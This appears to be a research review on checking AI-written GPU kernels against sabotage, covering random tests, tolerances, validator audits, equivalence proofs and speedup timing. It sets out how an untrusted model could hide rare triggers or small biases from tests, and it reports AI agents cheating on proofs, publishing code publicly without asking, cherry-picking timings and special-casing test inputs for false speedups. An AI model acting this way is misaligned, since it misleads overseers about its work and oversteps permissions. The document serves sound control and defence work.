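Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026), in *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, searched for bugs in 6,988 AI-written kernels that had passed random testing. Their tool, DIRIGO, analyses the code instead of sampling inputs, and looks for an input on which the kernel and the reference give different outputs. It found 600 faulty kernels, or 8.6 per cent. The true share could be higher, because DIRIGO reached no verdict on 3,047 kernels and ignores rounding errors. It found faults in 15 per cent of the other 3,941. Many of the kernels are near-duplicates, but the faults are spread over 68 of the 100 tasks.

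Of the 600 faults, 374 broke the rules of GPU programming, for example through data races or reads outside an array. The other 226 made the kernel compute the wrong function.

One of those 226 contained an ordinary mistake that random inputs did not reveal. The kernel had to add up a column of numbers, but its loop stopped one step early and left out half of them. The program then applied GELU, a function that turns any strongly negative number into almost zero. With the benchmark's random inputs, the full sum and the half sum were both strongly negative, so the correct and faulty versions returned almost the same answer. In a simulation of 400,000 outputs, the largest difference was 5 × 10⁻⁴, against a tolerance of 10⁻². More inputs of the same kind would hardly have helped, but inputs that made the sum positive would have exposed the bug.

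Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, report a much higher failure rate. They built a verifier with twelve checks, ten of which applied to a collection of 2,638 kernels that another system had accepted. The new verifier rejected 1,487 kernels that KernelBench's earlier check, with a tolerance of 10⁻², had accepted, and accepted only 14 that the earlier check had rejected. Of all the kernels, 62.1 per cent broke at least one requirement.

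Much of this depends on how kernels treat NaN and infinity. In 39.5 per cent of cases, the kernel failed a check that involves no tolerance, such as whether it returns NaN in the same places as the reference or gives identical results on repeated runs. Without the NaN-and-infinity check, that share falls to 8.7 per cent. A kernel that replaces a NaN with an ordinary number can hide a failed calculation during training, so the fault is real, but the kernel's author may never have meant to support such inputs. Shah and Shrestha traced 31 disputed kernels by hand and judged 16 broken outright, 8 faulty depending on the tolerance and 7 out of scope, so the figure of 1,487 is not a count of plainly broken kernels.

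### KernelAudit: six validators on the same candidates

The widest comparison of validators is by Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KernelAudit*. They ran six of them on 716 candidates from seven collections and compared the verdicts with a stricter audit of their own. To pass the audit, a candidate had to meet three obligations:

- **Semantic:** its outputs match the reference on valid inputs, within a justified tolerance.
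- **Implementation:** it does the core work itself wherever the task demands a custom kernel, instead of calling a library routine.
- **Measurement:** the reported time covers all the work that produces the output.

The audit tests the semantic obligation by running the candidate on a schedule of stress inputs, including repeated calls. It checks for forbidden library use by replacing the result of a suspect routine with random noise and checking whether the candidate's final output changes. It also compares the kernels that run with a list of 23,666 names from two Nvidia libraries. For timing, it checks for tampering with the clock and for work that continues after the clock has stopped.

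The audit passed 172 candidates, failed 397 and left 147 undecided. These verdicts give three error rates for each validator, all of which exclude the undecided candidates. The false-accept rate is the share of the validator's accepted candidates that failed the audit. The miss rate is the share of audit failures that the validator accepted, and the false-reject rate is the share of audit passes that it rejected.

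| Validator | Tolerance | Other checks | False-accept rate | Miss rate | False-reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA-Agent | 10⁻² | blocks some library calls | 56.4% | 51.1% | 8.7% |
| KernelBench | 10⁻⁴ (32-bit), 10⁻² (16-bit) | none | 65.8% | 75.1% | 9.9% |
| KernelGYM | 10⁻² | none | 66.9% | 83.1% | 5.2% |
| robust-kbench | 10⁻⁵ | none | 63.7% | 66.8% | 12.2% |
| DeepReinforce | 10⁻² | four timing checks | 62.6% | 67.8% | 6.4% |
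| MusaCoder | 10⁻² | scans the source for library calls | 51.7% | 42.6% | 8.1% |

The tolerance in robust-kbench is a thousand times stricter than KernelGYM's, but its false-accept rate is only about three percentage points lower, and it rejects more than twice as many sound candidates.

The explanation is that most failures did not involve wrong outputs. Li and colleagues found evidence of forbidden library use in 313 candidates and of wrong outputs in 118, with some overlap, and detected no timing violations. Comparing outputs cannot reveal a library call that returns the right answer. The two validators with some defence against library calls, CUDA-Agent and MusaCoder, therefore have the lowest false-accept rates. The figures include 60 candidates that Li and colleagues built to call libraries. The audit failed 56 of them. MusaCoder accepted one of those 56, but CUDA-Agent accepted 55,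 which raised its false-accept rate.

The ban on library calls was largely the study's own policy, as the instructions that produced most of the kernels contained no general ban. Someone worried about sabotage would usually prefer a well-tested library routine to new code from an untrusted model, so the share of accepted candidates with wrong values is more relevant. In the two main collections of AI-written kernels, that share was between 4.0 and 10.1 per cent, depending on the validator. This is close to DIRIGO's 8.6 per cent, but the studies are not independent, because both used kernels from the same archive.

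The audit also makes mistakes. Two people examined a sample of 120 candidates without seeing the audit's verdicts, and a third settled the 29 cases on which they disagreed. After weighting the sample to represent all 716 candidates, Li and colleagues estimate that the audit fails 96.4 per cent of the candidates that people consider defective but passes only 62.6 per cent of those they consider sound. Some of the disagreement between the audit and the reviewers is about policy, since the reviewers allowed library calls that the candidate had openly declared. In one case, Nvidia's libraries did 99.6 per cent of the GPU work and the candidate passed every output test. The audit failed it, but both reviewers accepted it because its description said that the matrix multiplications were unchanged.

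Under the human labels, the false-accept rates in the two main collections fall from 56.1–70.8 per cent to 44.2–51.6 per cent. Those labels are uncertain, because the two reviewers agreed in only 80 per cent of cases on whether a candidate had delegated its work to a library.

Many of the 147 undecided candidates may also be defective, since reviewers considered 8 of the 19 in their sample defective. The audit was most often inconclusive because the reference's own results differed too much between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic to justify a strict tolerance. Other common reasons were timeouts and code that would not build.

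Some defects depend on how many times the code runs or on the size of its input. One candidate gave correct answers on the first call but was badly wrong on the second and third, so a validator that calls each candidate once would have accepted it. The audit missed two of twelve planted defects in output values, one in a candidate that reused an old stored result and one in a candidate that worked only for a particular shape. Li and colleagues did not test code that adapts to evade the audit.

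### How to set the tolerance for each operation

Developers usually choose tolerances by hand. Shi searched the history of eleven open-source kernel libraries and estimates that developers loosened a test's tolerance about two and a half times as often as they tightened it. One test in vLLM, a program for serving language models, allowed an error of 0.5 and missed a bug that made the code read from the wrong place in memory. When the developers fixed the bug, they cut the tolerance to between 0.005 and 0.01.

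The simplest remedy is to measure how far correct kernels differ from a high-precision reference. In *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026), Sarkar records the largest error in each run of a correct kernel, then sets the limit for each operation and number format at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of these errors. For a 16-bit attention kernel, the limit fell from 0.05 to 0.000023. On seven planted bugs, the new limits raised the share of faulty cases caught from 73.2 to 82.4 per cent. False alarms rose from 0 to 20 out of 1,882.

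Sarkar's rule requires a correct kernel to start from, which a team may not have for a new operation. To set a relative tolerance without one, Li and colleagues run the reference in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic on the same input, take the 99th percentile of the differences, and multiply it by four. If the result exceeds 10⁻³, the audit reports the case as undecided instead of accepting a looser limit.

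A limit measured on some inputs can be badly wrong for others. When Shi applied Sarkar's rule to three kernel libraries, the rule wrongly flagged between 31 and 41 per cent of later runs of correct kernels. For one operation, Shi found that correct kernels needed a tolerance 20 times larger on rows of nearly zero values (0.125) than on ordinary random inputs (0.00625). A fixed tolerance wide enough for the near-zero rows is therefore far too loose for the random inputs.

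Shi's alternative is to calculate a separate limit for every output from the input itself. For a sum of n products, the rounding error should rarely exceed about

λ × √n × u × (|x₁y₁| + |x₂y₂| + … + |xₙyₙ|)

In this formula, u is the largest relative error from rounding one number, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic, and λ is a safety factor. The limit grows with √n rather than n because rounding errors partly cancel. For n = 4,096, this makes it 64 times tighter than a limit proportional to n, before the safety factor is applied. The formula uses the sizes of the products rather than the size of the result because in a sum such as 1,000 − 999.9, the result is small but the rounding error may not be. Shah and Shrestha also use a limit that grows with the square root of the length of the sum.

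Shi tested the method on 124 mutants, copies of real kernels with one small deliberate fault each. It caught 116 of them, while four sets of fixed tolerances each caught between 59 and 83. It raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct code on each of two GPUs. To use the method, somebody must write a reference that states the number format of every intermediate step, and must check that the hardware's rounding matches the rounding model. *KernelMutate* (2026) also uses mutants, to guide the validation of AI-written kernels.

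Even with a perfect tolerance, a check that accepts every correct output must also accept a faulty kernel's output if some correct kernel could have returned it. This limit applies to sabotage through many small errors in the same direction, like the 0.1 per cent per layer that grows to 8 per cent over 80 layers. In principle, a validator could average errors over many runs to look for a consistent bias. But Shi found that some correct kernels are biased too, including one whose errors went in the same direction in every run. A validator would therefore need to know how much bias is legitimate, a problem Shi leaves to future work.

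### Why random tests work better against accidents than against sabotage

Suppose a defect causes a visible error on a fraction p of the inputs that the tester might draw. The chance that n independent random tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the defect shows on half of all inputs, five tests miss it 3 per cent of the time. If it shows on 1 per cent of inputs, five tests miss it 95 per cent of the time, and the tester needs about 300 tests to cut that to 5 per cent. As a rule of thumb, if n tests produce no failures, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the defect shows on less than 3/n of all inputs.

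Many accidental bugs are likely to show up in any given random test, because the programmer made the mistake without regard to the tests. In Sarkar's collection, for example, a kernel that left out a square root failed all 30 of its cases. A saboteur, however, can choose how likely a test is to expose the defect. If the defect appears only when one position in the input holds a particular 32-bit value, and all such values are equally likely, each random test has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of exposing it, and a million tests have about a 0.02 per cent chance. Martínez and Sorensen consider testing "wholly inadequate" against hidden triggers of this kind. They argue for formal proofs instead, and supply verified kernels for 100 KernelBench tasks.

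None of the miss rates above comes from defects chosen to pass the tests. A competent saboteur would avoid defects that a validator is known to catch, so a blue team should expect higher miss rates against sabotage.

Random tests can still limit how often a saboteur's code does damage, if the inputs resemble real use. The limit of 3/n applies only to the kind of input the tester draws, and a defect that is rare among a benchmark's random numbers might be common in production. A blue team can therefore draw its test inputs from real traffic after the model has submitted its code. It also has to stop the code from recognising a test. Some benchmarks, such as KernelBench-Verified, keep their tests hidden for a similar reason.

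Under those conditions, the limit holds whether the defect is accidental or deliberate. If 1,000 randomly chosen production inputs all give acceptable results, the defect probably affects fewer than 0.3 per cent of production inputs. A service that handles a million requests a day could still return up to 3,000 wrong answers daily. A saboteur could also concentrate these errors on the few requests where they would do the most harm.

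## What can an equivalence proof guarantee, and where does it stop?

An equivalence proof shows that a candidate and its reference compute the same function on every permitted input, so it can rule out a rare trigger that a million random tests would probably miss. Current tools can do this for many GPU kernels, but they treat arithmetic as exact and accept only code that meets certain restrictions. The proofs also don't cover the program around the kernel or the kernel's speed.

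### How Volta compares two kernels

No procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents Volta, a tool that avoids this limit by accepting only kernels with a regular structure. Volta reads PTX, the lowest-level language that Nvidia documents for its GPUs, and must be able to work out the number of threads, the size of every array, every memory address and the outcome of every branch without knowing the data. Fast machine-learning kernels usually qualify, because developers tune them for fixed array sizes and plan the memory accesses in advance.

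Volta runs each kernel on symbols instead of numbers. Take softmax for a row of two values, x₀ and x₁. In the naive kernel, thread 0 computes exp(x₀) and thread 1 computes exp(x₁). Each thread writes its result to shared memory, waits at a barrier, adds up both exponentials and divides its own by the sum. With symbols as inputs, the outputs are formulas:

y₀ = exp(x₀) / (exp(x₀) + exp(x₁))

y₁ = exp(x₁) / (exp(x₀) + exp(x₁))

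During this run, Volta also checks for data races. It runs thread 0 as far as the barrier, then thread 1, and records which thread read or wrote each memory location. Once both threads have reached the barrier, it clears the record, because accesses before a barrier cannot clash with accesses after it. If the kernel had no barrier, thread 0 would read the location meant for exp(x₁) and thread 1 would then write to it. Volta would report this as a race even if the kernel had given the right answer on every test run.

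Volta simulates the threads in only one order, although the hardware could run them in many others. One order is enough because of a property called confluence. Two steps by different threads can be swapped without changing the result, as long as neither writes to a location the other uses. In a race-free kernel, this is true of any two such steps between barriers, so a series of swaps can turn any possible order into any other. Driscoll and colleagues proved confluence in Agda, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a formal proof).

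The optimised kernel in this example is online softmax, which the widely used FlashAttention kernel relies on. It subtracts the largest value in the row from every input, so that the exponentials cannot become too large for the number format. To avoid an extra pass over the row, it finds the largest value while it is already adding up the exponentials. It keeps a running maximum m, which starts at −∞, and a running sum d, which starts at 0. For each new value v it computes

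m′ = max(m, v)

d′ = d × exp(m − m′) + exp(v − m′)

The factor exp(m − m′) rescales the old sum to the new maximum. After x₀, the maximum is x₀ and the sum is exp(0) = 1. After x₁, the maximum is M = max(x₀, x₁) and the sum is exp(x₀ − M) + exp(x₁ − M). The first output is therefore

y₀ = exp(x₀ − M) / (exp(x₀ − M) + exp(x₁ − M))

A person would multiply the top and bottom by exp(M) and recognise the naive formula. Volta subtracts one formula from the other and checks whether the difference is always zero. Over a common denominator, the numerator of the difference is

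exp(x₀) × (exp(x₀ − M) + exp(x₁ − M)) − exp(x₀ − M) × (exp(x₀) + exp(x₁))

= exp(2x₀ − M) + exp(x₀ + x₁ − M) − exp(2x₀ − M) − exp(x₀ + x₁ − M)

= 0

Every term cancels, and the same calculation works for y₁, so the two kernels are equivalent.

Volta can also rely on this method to show that two formulas differ. Driscoll and colleagues proved that a sum of the form

p₁(x) × exp(h₁(x)) + … + pₘ(x) × exp(hₘ(x)),

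where the p's and h's are polynomials and no two exponents are the same, is zero for all inputs only if every p is zero. Roughly speaking, the term with the fastest-growing exponent eventually outgrows all the others, so they cannot cancel it. Suppose the online kernel had the padding bug from the previous section, which adds an extra exp(0) = 1 to the sum. One term, exp(x₀), would then be left over after the cancellation. It stays in the formula even when a large value in the row would hide the error from a test.

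The published results cover 26 comparisons, three of them between a kernel and itself, and each took less than three minutes. The kernels compared include a convolution kernel that a language model had optimised over 13 rounds to about 1.8 times PyTorch's speed, and three matrix multiplications written by Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Volta rejected three of the seven kernels in a well-known Nvidia tutorial. Those three rely on groups of 32 threads running in step, which Nvidia's software no longer guarantees. While checking the convolution kernel, Driscoll and colleagues found code in which 64 threads read an array of 48 elements. Current GPUs return zeros for the 16 out-of-bounds reads, so no test fails, and Nvidia's memory checker can miss them too.

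In a control evaluation, an equivalence proof helps most against hidden triggers. Code that checks an input for a secret value has to branch on that input. Volta represents the input as a symbol with no concrete value, so it rejects the kernel. If the saboteur disguises the trigger as arithmetic, the extra terms do not cancel out of the formula. A proof over exact numbers also catches a kernel that makes every result 0.1 per cent too large, since 1.001 × y is not y. Unless the tool has a bug, the miss rate for these kinds of defect should be zero, however rare the trigger is and whoever planted it.

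### Four other routes and how much they cover

*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) starts from finished kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's main language for GPU code. A language model adds annotations that state which thread may use which memory, and an existing verifier, VerCors, checks them. VerCors gives each memory location a total permission of 1. A thread needs the whole permission to write and any fraction of it to read, so two threads can never write to the same location at once.

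Martínez and Sorensen have AI agents write new kernels in Kuiper, a language in which the programmer must supply the proof along with the code. The Kuiper tools then translate the checked program into CUDA.

*Tensor Algebra Equivalence Checker* (Taneja, St. John and Serrino, 2026) reduces a PyTorch or Triton kernel and its baseline to formulas for single numbers. It passes these to Z3, a general-purpose solver that looks for an input on which the formulas differ or proves that none exists.

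*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to write proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. A fixed translator turns the kernel's text into Lean data, and LARK checks the translation by converting it back and comparing every byte with the original. An agent must then prove that the kernel has no data races. It next divides the kernel into segments that are easier to reason about and proves that the segmented version behaves like the original. Finally, it proves that the segments together compute the PyTorch function.

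| System | Starting point | No races or memory faults | Same function as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWright | AI-written CUDA kernels for 100 single-operation tasks (KernelBench Level 1) | 74 of 100 | 14 of 100 |
| Kuiper | New kernels for the same 100 tasks | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100, with a few proof steps still assumed |
| Tensor algebra checker | Optimised kernels for some of the same tasks | not covered | 16 proved, 2 found faulty |
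| LARK | AI-written kernels for 12 single and 5 combined operations | races only | 10 of 12 and 5 of 5 |
| LARK | Kernels from 5 open-source projects | races only | 9 of 10, after changes |

These success rates are not directly comparable. Kuiper's agents could choose a design that was easy to prove, whereas the other systems had to work with the kernel they were given. Martínez and Sorensen also put correctness first, and their kernels are not yet competitive with hand-tuned CUDA, so the proofs are of limited use to someone who wants fast code.

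ProofWright's 14 equivalence proofs all concern operations in which each thread computes one output independently, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. It could not handle sums across threads, which matrix multiplication and softmax need. Twenty-six kernels had no safety proof, and Chatterjee and colleagues attribute 17 of these failures to the solver's instability, meaning that a small, harmless change to the code or annotations can make a proof fail. With manual work, they got one of these 17 to verify. The verifier is still useful for finding real faults, such as one in a kernel written by GPT-4.1, where several groups of threads wrote to the same outputs whenever the input length was not a multiple of four. The kernel had passed repeated unit tests, and Nvidia's race checker also missed the fault.

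Both of the faulty kernels that the tensor algebra checker found had already passed numerical tests. One contained a constant with too few digits, which caused an error about a hundredth the size of a typical tolerance. Whether this matters depends on the application, and an exact check will reject some approximations that an engineer would accept. The method works for code without loops, and Taneja and colleagues describe it as early work. General solvers can also fail on harder kernels. When Driscoll and colleagues gave Z3 the formulas from three FlashAttention kernels that Volta had verified, it solved none of them.

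LARK's results depend heavily on the model that writes the proofs. On PTX, GLM 5.3 proved 10 of the 12 single-operation kernels, while two smaller models proved 3 each. GLM 5.3 also proved 10 on HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, and 9 on CUDA. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 proved all five combined operations, while GLM 5.3 proved one. The kernels that no model could prove on PTX were probably sound, because Zhang and colleagues found no false statement among them, only proofs that ran out of attempts or money. A blue team that required proofs would therefore probably have rejected two sound kernels out of twelve. If all twelve originally took equally long and each accepted kernel ran 100 times faster, the overall speedup would be only about 6-fold.

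The production result needs more caution because the theorems are about adapted versions of the kernels. Zhang and colleagues had to adapt all ten before LARK could read them, and nine of the adaptations changed what the code means. For example, they treated a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. LARK rejected the tenth kernel, a softmax from the llm.c project, because one thread reads an output cell while another may be writing to it. This race is also in the published code, but the kernel discards the value it reads, so the race is harmless and comparing outputs could not have revealed it.

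LARK also rejected all 42 faulty kernels that Zhang and colleagues made by changing one thing in a verified kernel, such as a loop limit or a barrier. They didn't design these faults to fool the checker, so the reason to expect LARK to reject a saboteur's faulty kernels too is the logic of its method rather than these 42 examples.

### Why the prover does not have to be trusted

The untrusted model can write both the kernel and its proof. Finding a proof is hard. Opus 5.5 read an average of 107 million tokens (word fragments) for each combined operation it proved, mostly the same conversation sent again at each attempt. GLM 5.3 cost about $73 per proved kernel on the simpler tasks. Lean then checks the proof mechanically, testing each step against fixed rules regardless of who wrote it. If any step is invalid, whether by mistake or by design, the proof fails and the kernel gets no certificate.

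This protection works only if the prover cannot choose what to prove. Otherwise, a model could prove a true but irrelevant statement, or one that holds for any kernel because no input can meet its conditions. In LARK, fixed code generates the theorem from the task's list of inputs and outputs, which exists before the kernel does. Zhang and colleagues also proved, once for all tasks, that some input meets the conditions. In Kuiper, the agents write the specification and a person reviews it. Martínez and Sorensen consider that manageable because specifications are short and reusable, but they report that their agents repeatedly cheated early on. Some submitted wrappers that just called PyTorch, and others wrote connecting code that bypassed the verified kernel.

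Proof languages also contain commands that make the checker accept a step without proof, which programmers use as placeholders while they work. Kuiper's developers search the finished text for these commands, and LARK has Lean list every assumption a theorem depends on. The few unproved steps remaining in Kuiper concern which resources are visible to which parts of the hardware. A blue team should count these steps as assumptions.

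The checker can contain errors too. Martínez and Sorensen acknowledge that solvers, translators and proof checkers have all had bugs that let false statements through. An honest model is unlikely to trigger such a bug, but a hostile one might search for one. This favours systems in which only a small part has to be correct. Volta's formal proof covers confluence but not the program that implements it or the procedure that compares formulas, so both must be trusted. LARK relies on a long-established result about race-free programs that nobody has yet proved inside its Lean model. For important kernels, a blue team could require certificates from two tools that share little software.

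The prover also needs the same confinement as any other untrusted agent. During the Kuiper project, one background agent published a branch of the code to a public site without asking, and the developers then banned network operations unless they were confirmed. LARK exports each certificate as a separate Lean project, so someone else can check it on a machine the model has never used.

### Errors in the specification

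A proof can be valid and still concern the wrong function, as appears to have happened in ProofWright's paper. Its agent correctly proved that the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, equals (x + |x|) / 2. The code and annotation printed in the paper omit the brackets, so both compute x + |x| / 2. For x = 2 that gives 3 instead of 2, and for x = −2 it gives −1 instead of 0. The brackets may have been lost when the paper was prepared, but because the code and annotation contain the same formula, the verifier would not detect the error. A language model writes the annotation, and Chatterjee and colleagues checked the results by hand. They plan to replace the model with a fixed translation program.

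The definitions of individual machine operations can also be wrong. LARK's developers run each operation on a real GPU with random inputs and compare the results with the Lean definition. The tests exposed one definition that gave eˣ for an instruction that computes 2ˣ. An agent also writes the Lean version of each PyTorch function, and no proof shows that it matches the original, so the developers test it against PyTorch.

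Human review and testing therefore have to catch specification errors. A reviewer can check a one-line definition of softmax much more reliably than 300 lines of PTX, and can reuse it for every later softmax kernel. Running the specification and the reference on the same inputs would immediately expose a mistake like the missing brackets. The reviewer or a trusted model should write the specification before the untrusted model submits anything.

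### What exact arithmetic and fixed sizes leave open

Volta and LARK treat the numbers in a kernel as exact, so they would accept (x + 2,048) − 2,048 in place of x, although in half precision that expression evaluates to 0 when x = 1. Volta also ignores changes of number format, so it would accept a kernel that keeps a running sum in 16 bits where the reference uses 32. Kuiper's proofs for sums and matrix products show that the result approximates the right value, but they set no limit on the error.

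Driscoll and colleagues chose exact arithmetic because a check that required identical rounding would reject nearly every fast kernel. Other researchers' tools calculate a worst-case rounding error, but the bound is too large to be useful for reordered sums on contrived inputs. Checking numerical accuracy therefore requires tests against a high-precision reference, with a limit calculated for each output. The proof catches a consistent change to the formula and the tests limit the effect of rounding, but a small bias that arises only from rounding and stays within the limit can still pass both.

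LARK's integers can grow without limit, so its proofs miss index overflow. On a real machine, an index that exceeds its format wraps round and points to the wrong place in memory. LARK's theorems also do not cover infinities or NaN inputs. Tests therefore need to include the largest permitted sizes and these special values.

A Volta proof applies to one set of array sizes, so a proof for matrices with 4,096 rows does not cover matrices with 4,095. ProofWright's safety proofs also hold only under certain conditions, such as a block of exactly 256 threads. The program that calls the kernel should check these conditions on every call and run the reference when they do not hold. Kuiper can avoid much of this problem because one proof can cover a family of sizes, layouts and number formats.

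Volta's published evaluation compares only the first block of threads in each kernel and assumes that the other blocks behave the same way. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary code, where all blocks run the same instructions on different tiles. With an untrusted model, the blue team has to check every block, because the code can read its block index and behave differently depending on the result. Driscoll and colleagues note that separate machines could check the blocks in parallel, but that this might take too much compute for the largest models.

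The tools cannot handle some kernels at all. Volta does not support square roots, trigonometric functions or copying that continues in the background while the threads compute. It also rejects kernels that sort values or pick out the largest few, because they must branch on the data. LARK rejects kernels that use 8-bit numbers, the 16-bit bf16 format common in AI training, or Nvidia's newest matrix instructions. Kernels within these limits can still be fast. The 17 PTX kernels that Zhang and colleagues tested all stay within them and ran on average 2.6 times as fast as the output of PyTorch's own compiler, although LARK proved only 15 of them. But one of the two unproved kernels, the batched matrix multiplication, took 1.3 times as long as the version in Nvidia's library, which uses the matrix instructions that LARK rejects. The most heavily optimised candidates are therefore often the hardest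 to prove. For those, the blue team must either rely on stricter tests and a monitor's reading of the code, or run the reference instead.

### What lies outside the proved kernel

LARK's theorem covers only the memory regions that hold the declared outputs. It models memory as unbounded, so a write outside an array causes no error and changes nothing the theorem covers. LARK could therefore certify a kernel that returns the right matrix but also overwrites part of another user's data. ProofWright's safety proof or Kuiper's type rules can rule out such writes, because both require every access to stay within its array. Where neither applies, the blue team can run the kernel under a memory checker and keep other users' data out of the process that runs it.

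The ordinary code that launches the kernel needs separate treatment. It reserves memory, passes the array sizes and decides which kernel to run. Even in the Kuiper project this code is unverified, though the developers kept it very simple and reviewed it by hand. That review was necessary because a proof is useless if the program never calls the proved kernel, as the dishonest early submissions show. It would be safest for the blue team to write the launching code from the task's list of inputs and outputs, and to take only the kernel from the untrusted model. This would also deny the model the file and network access that makes outside effects dangerous.

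Before a GPU can run CUDA or PTX code, Nvidia's tools must translate it into machine code that Nvidia does not document. A bug in that translation, or in the chip, can break a correct kernel. The untrusted model does not directly control these faults, although it might choose code that triggers a known one. The blue team should test the compiled kernel on the type of GPU that will run it. It should also record a digital fingerprint of the compiled file, so that nobody can swap in a different version unnoticed after the check.

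None of these proofs covers speed. A proved kernel may be slower than the reference, and the code that launches it may interfere with the clock. Martínez and Sorensen suggest that later versions of Kuiper could record properties such as how much memory a kernel copies, which would give a reviewer some idea of its speed. Until then, only an independent measurement can establish the speedup.

### Proofs for ordinary processor code

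Researchers have worked on equivalence checking for ordinary programs for more than fifty years. Its most established use is in compilers, where a checker compares the code before and after an optimisation. Alive2, for example, does this for LLVM, a compiler framework used by many programming languages, but it checks loops only up to a limited number of repetitions. According to Driscoll and colleagues, state-of-the-art checkers handle single-threaded programs that work with integers. Programs that share memory between threads, or read files and network messages, are much harder to check.

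One advantage of speed patches over new kernels is that the old code is available in the same language. If a patch rewrites a short function that only does integer arithmetic, a blue team may be able to prove the old and new versions equivalent. Such a proof would catch a removed safety check, provided the permitted inputs include damaged data. A proof would be much less practical for a patch that changes how a database stores its records, because the two versions no longer have matching internal states to compare. For most whole-program patches, proofs can therefore cover only selected functions, and tests and review have to cover the rest.

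## Can the measured speedup be trusted?

A reported speedup can be trusted only if the evaluator controls the clock, the inputs and the baseline code. The speedup is the baseline's running time divided by the candidate's, so it comes out too high if the candidate skips work, the baseline is needlessly slow, or the clock misses part of the candidate's work. Researchers have found all three faults in AI-written code, though none of the models was acting as a saboteur. The opposite problem, in which a model deliberately writes slower code than it could, is harder to detect.

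### How to time a kernel

The processor that launches a GPU kernel adds it to a queue and carries on without waiting for it to finish, so a timer around the launch may measure only the time needed to queue the work. Evaluators instead put one marker in the queue before the kernel and another after it. The GPU records the time when it reaches each marker, and the evaluators wait for the GPU to finish (called synchronisation) before reading the two times.

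The first few runs are often slow, so evaluators discard them as warm-ups and average many later runs. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Nvidia, uses 10 warm-up runs and three trials of 50 timed runs each. It overwrites 256 MB of GPU memory before every run to clear the cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. Otherwise, when a kernel runs repeatedly on the same input, its data might already be in the cache, and the kernel would finish sooner than in real use.

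A GPU's clock speed also changes with temperature and workload. Lin and colleagues lock it at a fixed frequency. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) leaves the clock unlocked, but times all competing kernels back to back on identical inputs and reports only ratios. These changes can hide real speedups as well as create false ones. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, describe a timing loop that paused between runs. The GPU slowed down during the pauses, which led them to withdraw a genuine result.

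Very short kernels are hard to time because launching them takes longer than running them. Suppose launching adds 5 microseconds to each version and the kernel itself drops from 4 microseconds to 1. The measured time falls from 9 to 6, so a 4-fold speedup looks like a 1.5-fold one. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark, enlarged dozens of tasks for this reason. The running time of its ReLU task, which replaces negative numbers with zero, rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

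Small differences in measured speed may be due to chance. *GPUPhysBench* (2026) counts a kernel as faster only if it runs at more than 1.05 times the reference's speed. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical test instead. It ranks the running times of both versions together and records a speedup of exactly 1 unless the candidate's ranks would be unlikely to arise by chance. The threshold is lenient, since about one in ten candidates that changed nothing would still be recorded as slightly faster on a given input.

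Testing the speedup doesn't help if the model can choose which measurement to report. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude Mythos Preview had finished optimising a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded a lucky 7.473, only 1.4 per cent faster, as a new best. Evaluators can prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance, doing the timing themselves and reporting the median.

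### Work that the candidate skips

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a Meta and Stanford study unrelated to LARK, reports that its highest speedup came from code that skipped the computation. The task was ReLU, and all the test inputs were positive, so the correct output was the same as the input. GPT-5.5 wrote code that returned the input unchanged if the array had exactly the dimensions used in the test, and ran a proper ReLU kernel otherwise. The benchmark passed this code and scored it at 374 times PyTorch's speed.

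Tests with varied array sizes would have missed this shortcut, because the code is correct at every other size. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the sizes fixed and vary the values. Their hidden tests run each candidate on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. The negated inputs exposed the ReLU kernel and caught more failures than any other set. A validator needs to vary sizes and values together, and also to test new values at the exact sizes it will time.

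Agarwal and colleagues found two false speedups on the softmax task whose tolerance is far too loose. One kernel wrote only 0.3 per cent of its output and scored 283 times the baseline's speed. The other applied softmax to chunks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows and scored a believable 1.741 times, and the researchers treated it as their best result for two days. The outputs in each softmax row should add up to 1, but this kernel's added up to 384, the number of chunks in a row. Checking a known property like this takes very little compute and doesn't depend on a tolerance for each output.

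A candidate can also skip work by storing an answer and returning it when the same input comes back. Budanaz and colleagues deliberately weakened their benchmark by keeping the inputs fixed, and one model's code, which stored its answer, was measured at 5,309 times the baseline's speed. On new inputs the same code was still 20 times faster than the baseline, so it also contained a real optimisation.

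Sometimes a speedup is misleading because the task is flawed. Zhang and colleagues excluded three problems whose correct output is zero for any input. GPT-5.5 had identified this and returned zeros, for a reported speedup of up to 235 times. Its answers were correct, but they don't measure its skill at writing kernels.

### A baseline that is slower than it should be

Recent Nvidia GPUs can multiply 32-bit matrices much faster in TF32, a format with coarser rounding that Triton uses by default. PyTorch users can turn TF32 on with one line of code, but KernelBench's usual baseline leaves it off. A candidate that only turns it on therefore looks like a fast new kernel. Zhang and colleagues estimate that TF32 makes the PyTorch baseline more than 1.5 times faster on 24 per cent of the problems.

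Seven models attempted KernelBench's 250 problems with TF32 on and with the hidden tests. Each model made five independent attempts at each problem, without feedback, and its fastest correct kernel counted. GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed under the original rules, but only 0.88 times under the stricter rules.

| Model | Average speed relative to PyTorch | Share of problems on which it beat PyTorch |
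|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88× | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80× | 51.4% |
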